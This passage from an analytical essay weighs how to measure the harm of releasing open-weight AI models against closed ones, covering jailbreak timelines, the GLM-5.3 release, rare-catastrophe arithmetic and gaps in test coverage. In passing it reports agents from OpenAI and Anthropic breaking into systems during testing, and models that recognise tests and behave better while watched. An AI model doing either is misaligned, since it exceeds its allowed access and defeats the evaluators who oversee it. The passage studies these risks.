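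This method also shows why eight 13-day jailbreaks differ from one that lasts 90 days. Clymer and colleagues count an attempt only if a beginner spends more than two weeks on it. A 13-day jailbreak ends before that, although a patient attacker could resume during the next one. In one of their simulations, the risk passed the developer's limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a repair within one month was fast enough. They leave open the problem of faster harms, such as a cyberattack, which may take only hours. They also call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

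Real attacks could supply better inputs, and the release of GLM-5.3 gave a first, rough indication. In early autumn, more than a month after the model became available for anyone to download, Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence of extra harm. He concluded that publishing even Claude Mythos in April would have accelerated cyber risk without causing a sudden jump. A wave of newly disclosed critical flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it.

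Neither the quiet month nor the wave of disclosures shows how much harm GLM-5.3 caused. Defenders disclose flaws too, attackers need more than a flaw to do damage, and closed models were also improving. A better study would compare crimes the model made easier with similar crimes it did not make easier, before and after its release.

### Harm that the calculation leaves out

A short record of harm is poor evidence about rare catastrophes. Suppose an open model leads to $1 million of ordinary damage a day and also has a one in 100,000 chance each day of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The risk of disaster adds an average of $10 million a day, ten times the ordinary damage. Yet the disaster has a 99.9% chance of not happening within 90 days, so researchers who looked only at recorded losses would miss most of the risk. For the worst harms, they have to rely on tests of what the model can do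 and expert judgement about how attackers could use it.

The calculation also counts only harm that people do with a model. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents during testing would add no days to the closed models' total, because nobody had used a jailbreak. Bowen and colleagues' two tests don't cover such misconduct either. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Even if they are right, someone choosing between two particular models needs to know how each behaves. Gray Swan has tested 54 models for resistance to chemical and biological misuse, but only 20 for cheating.

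Each release can also make the next one happen sooner. If other developers learn from an open model and publish a more capable one a month earlier than they would have without it, that month of extra exposure counts toward the first model's total. A closed release can have the same effect if competitors train on its outputs. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the release, so the calculation should use a range of dates for when a substitute would have appeared, not a single date.

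### How the comparison can go wrong

Differences in the models' abilities can distort the comparison in either direction. An open model that is several months behind a closed one may look safer because it can't carry out harder attacks, or less safe because its developer spent less on safety training. Neither result would come from publishing the weights.

Testers could avoid this problem by testing the same model twice, once on its developer's service and once as an altered download. Any difference would come from the release and what people did with it. Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek with and without filters came close to this, but it did not include altered copies.

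Uneven coverage can also make a comparison misleading. Across Arena's 15 open models, an average of 15% of runs ended with the agent complying, and 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once in five attempts. Arena had not yet tested any closed models in the same way, so these figures don't show that open models are less safe than closed ones. The open models also ranged from 3.6% to 44.2%, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Coverage is uneven in incident reports too.

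Finally, some models recognise when they are being tested, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common. If one model in a matched pair recognises tests more often, it may score better without being safer. Testers can check whether its written reasoning mentions a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Records of real use would be a better check, but for an open model, auditors would have to collect them from the many companies that host it.
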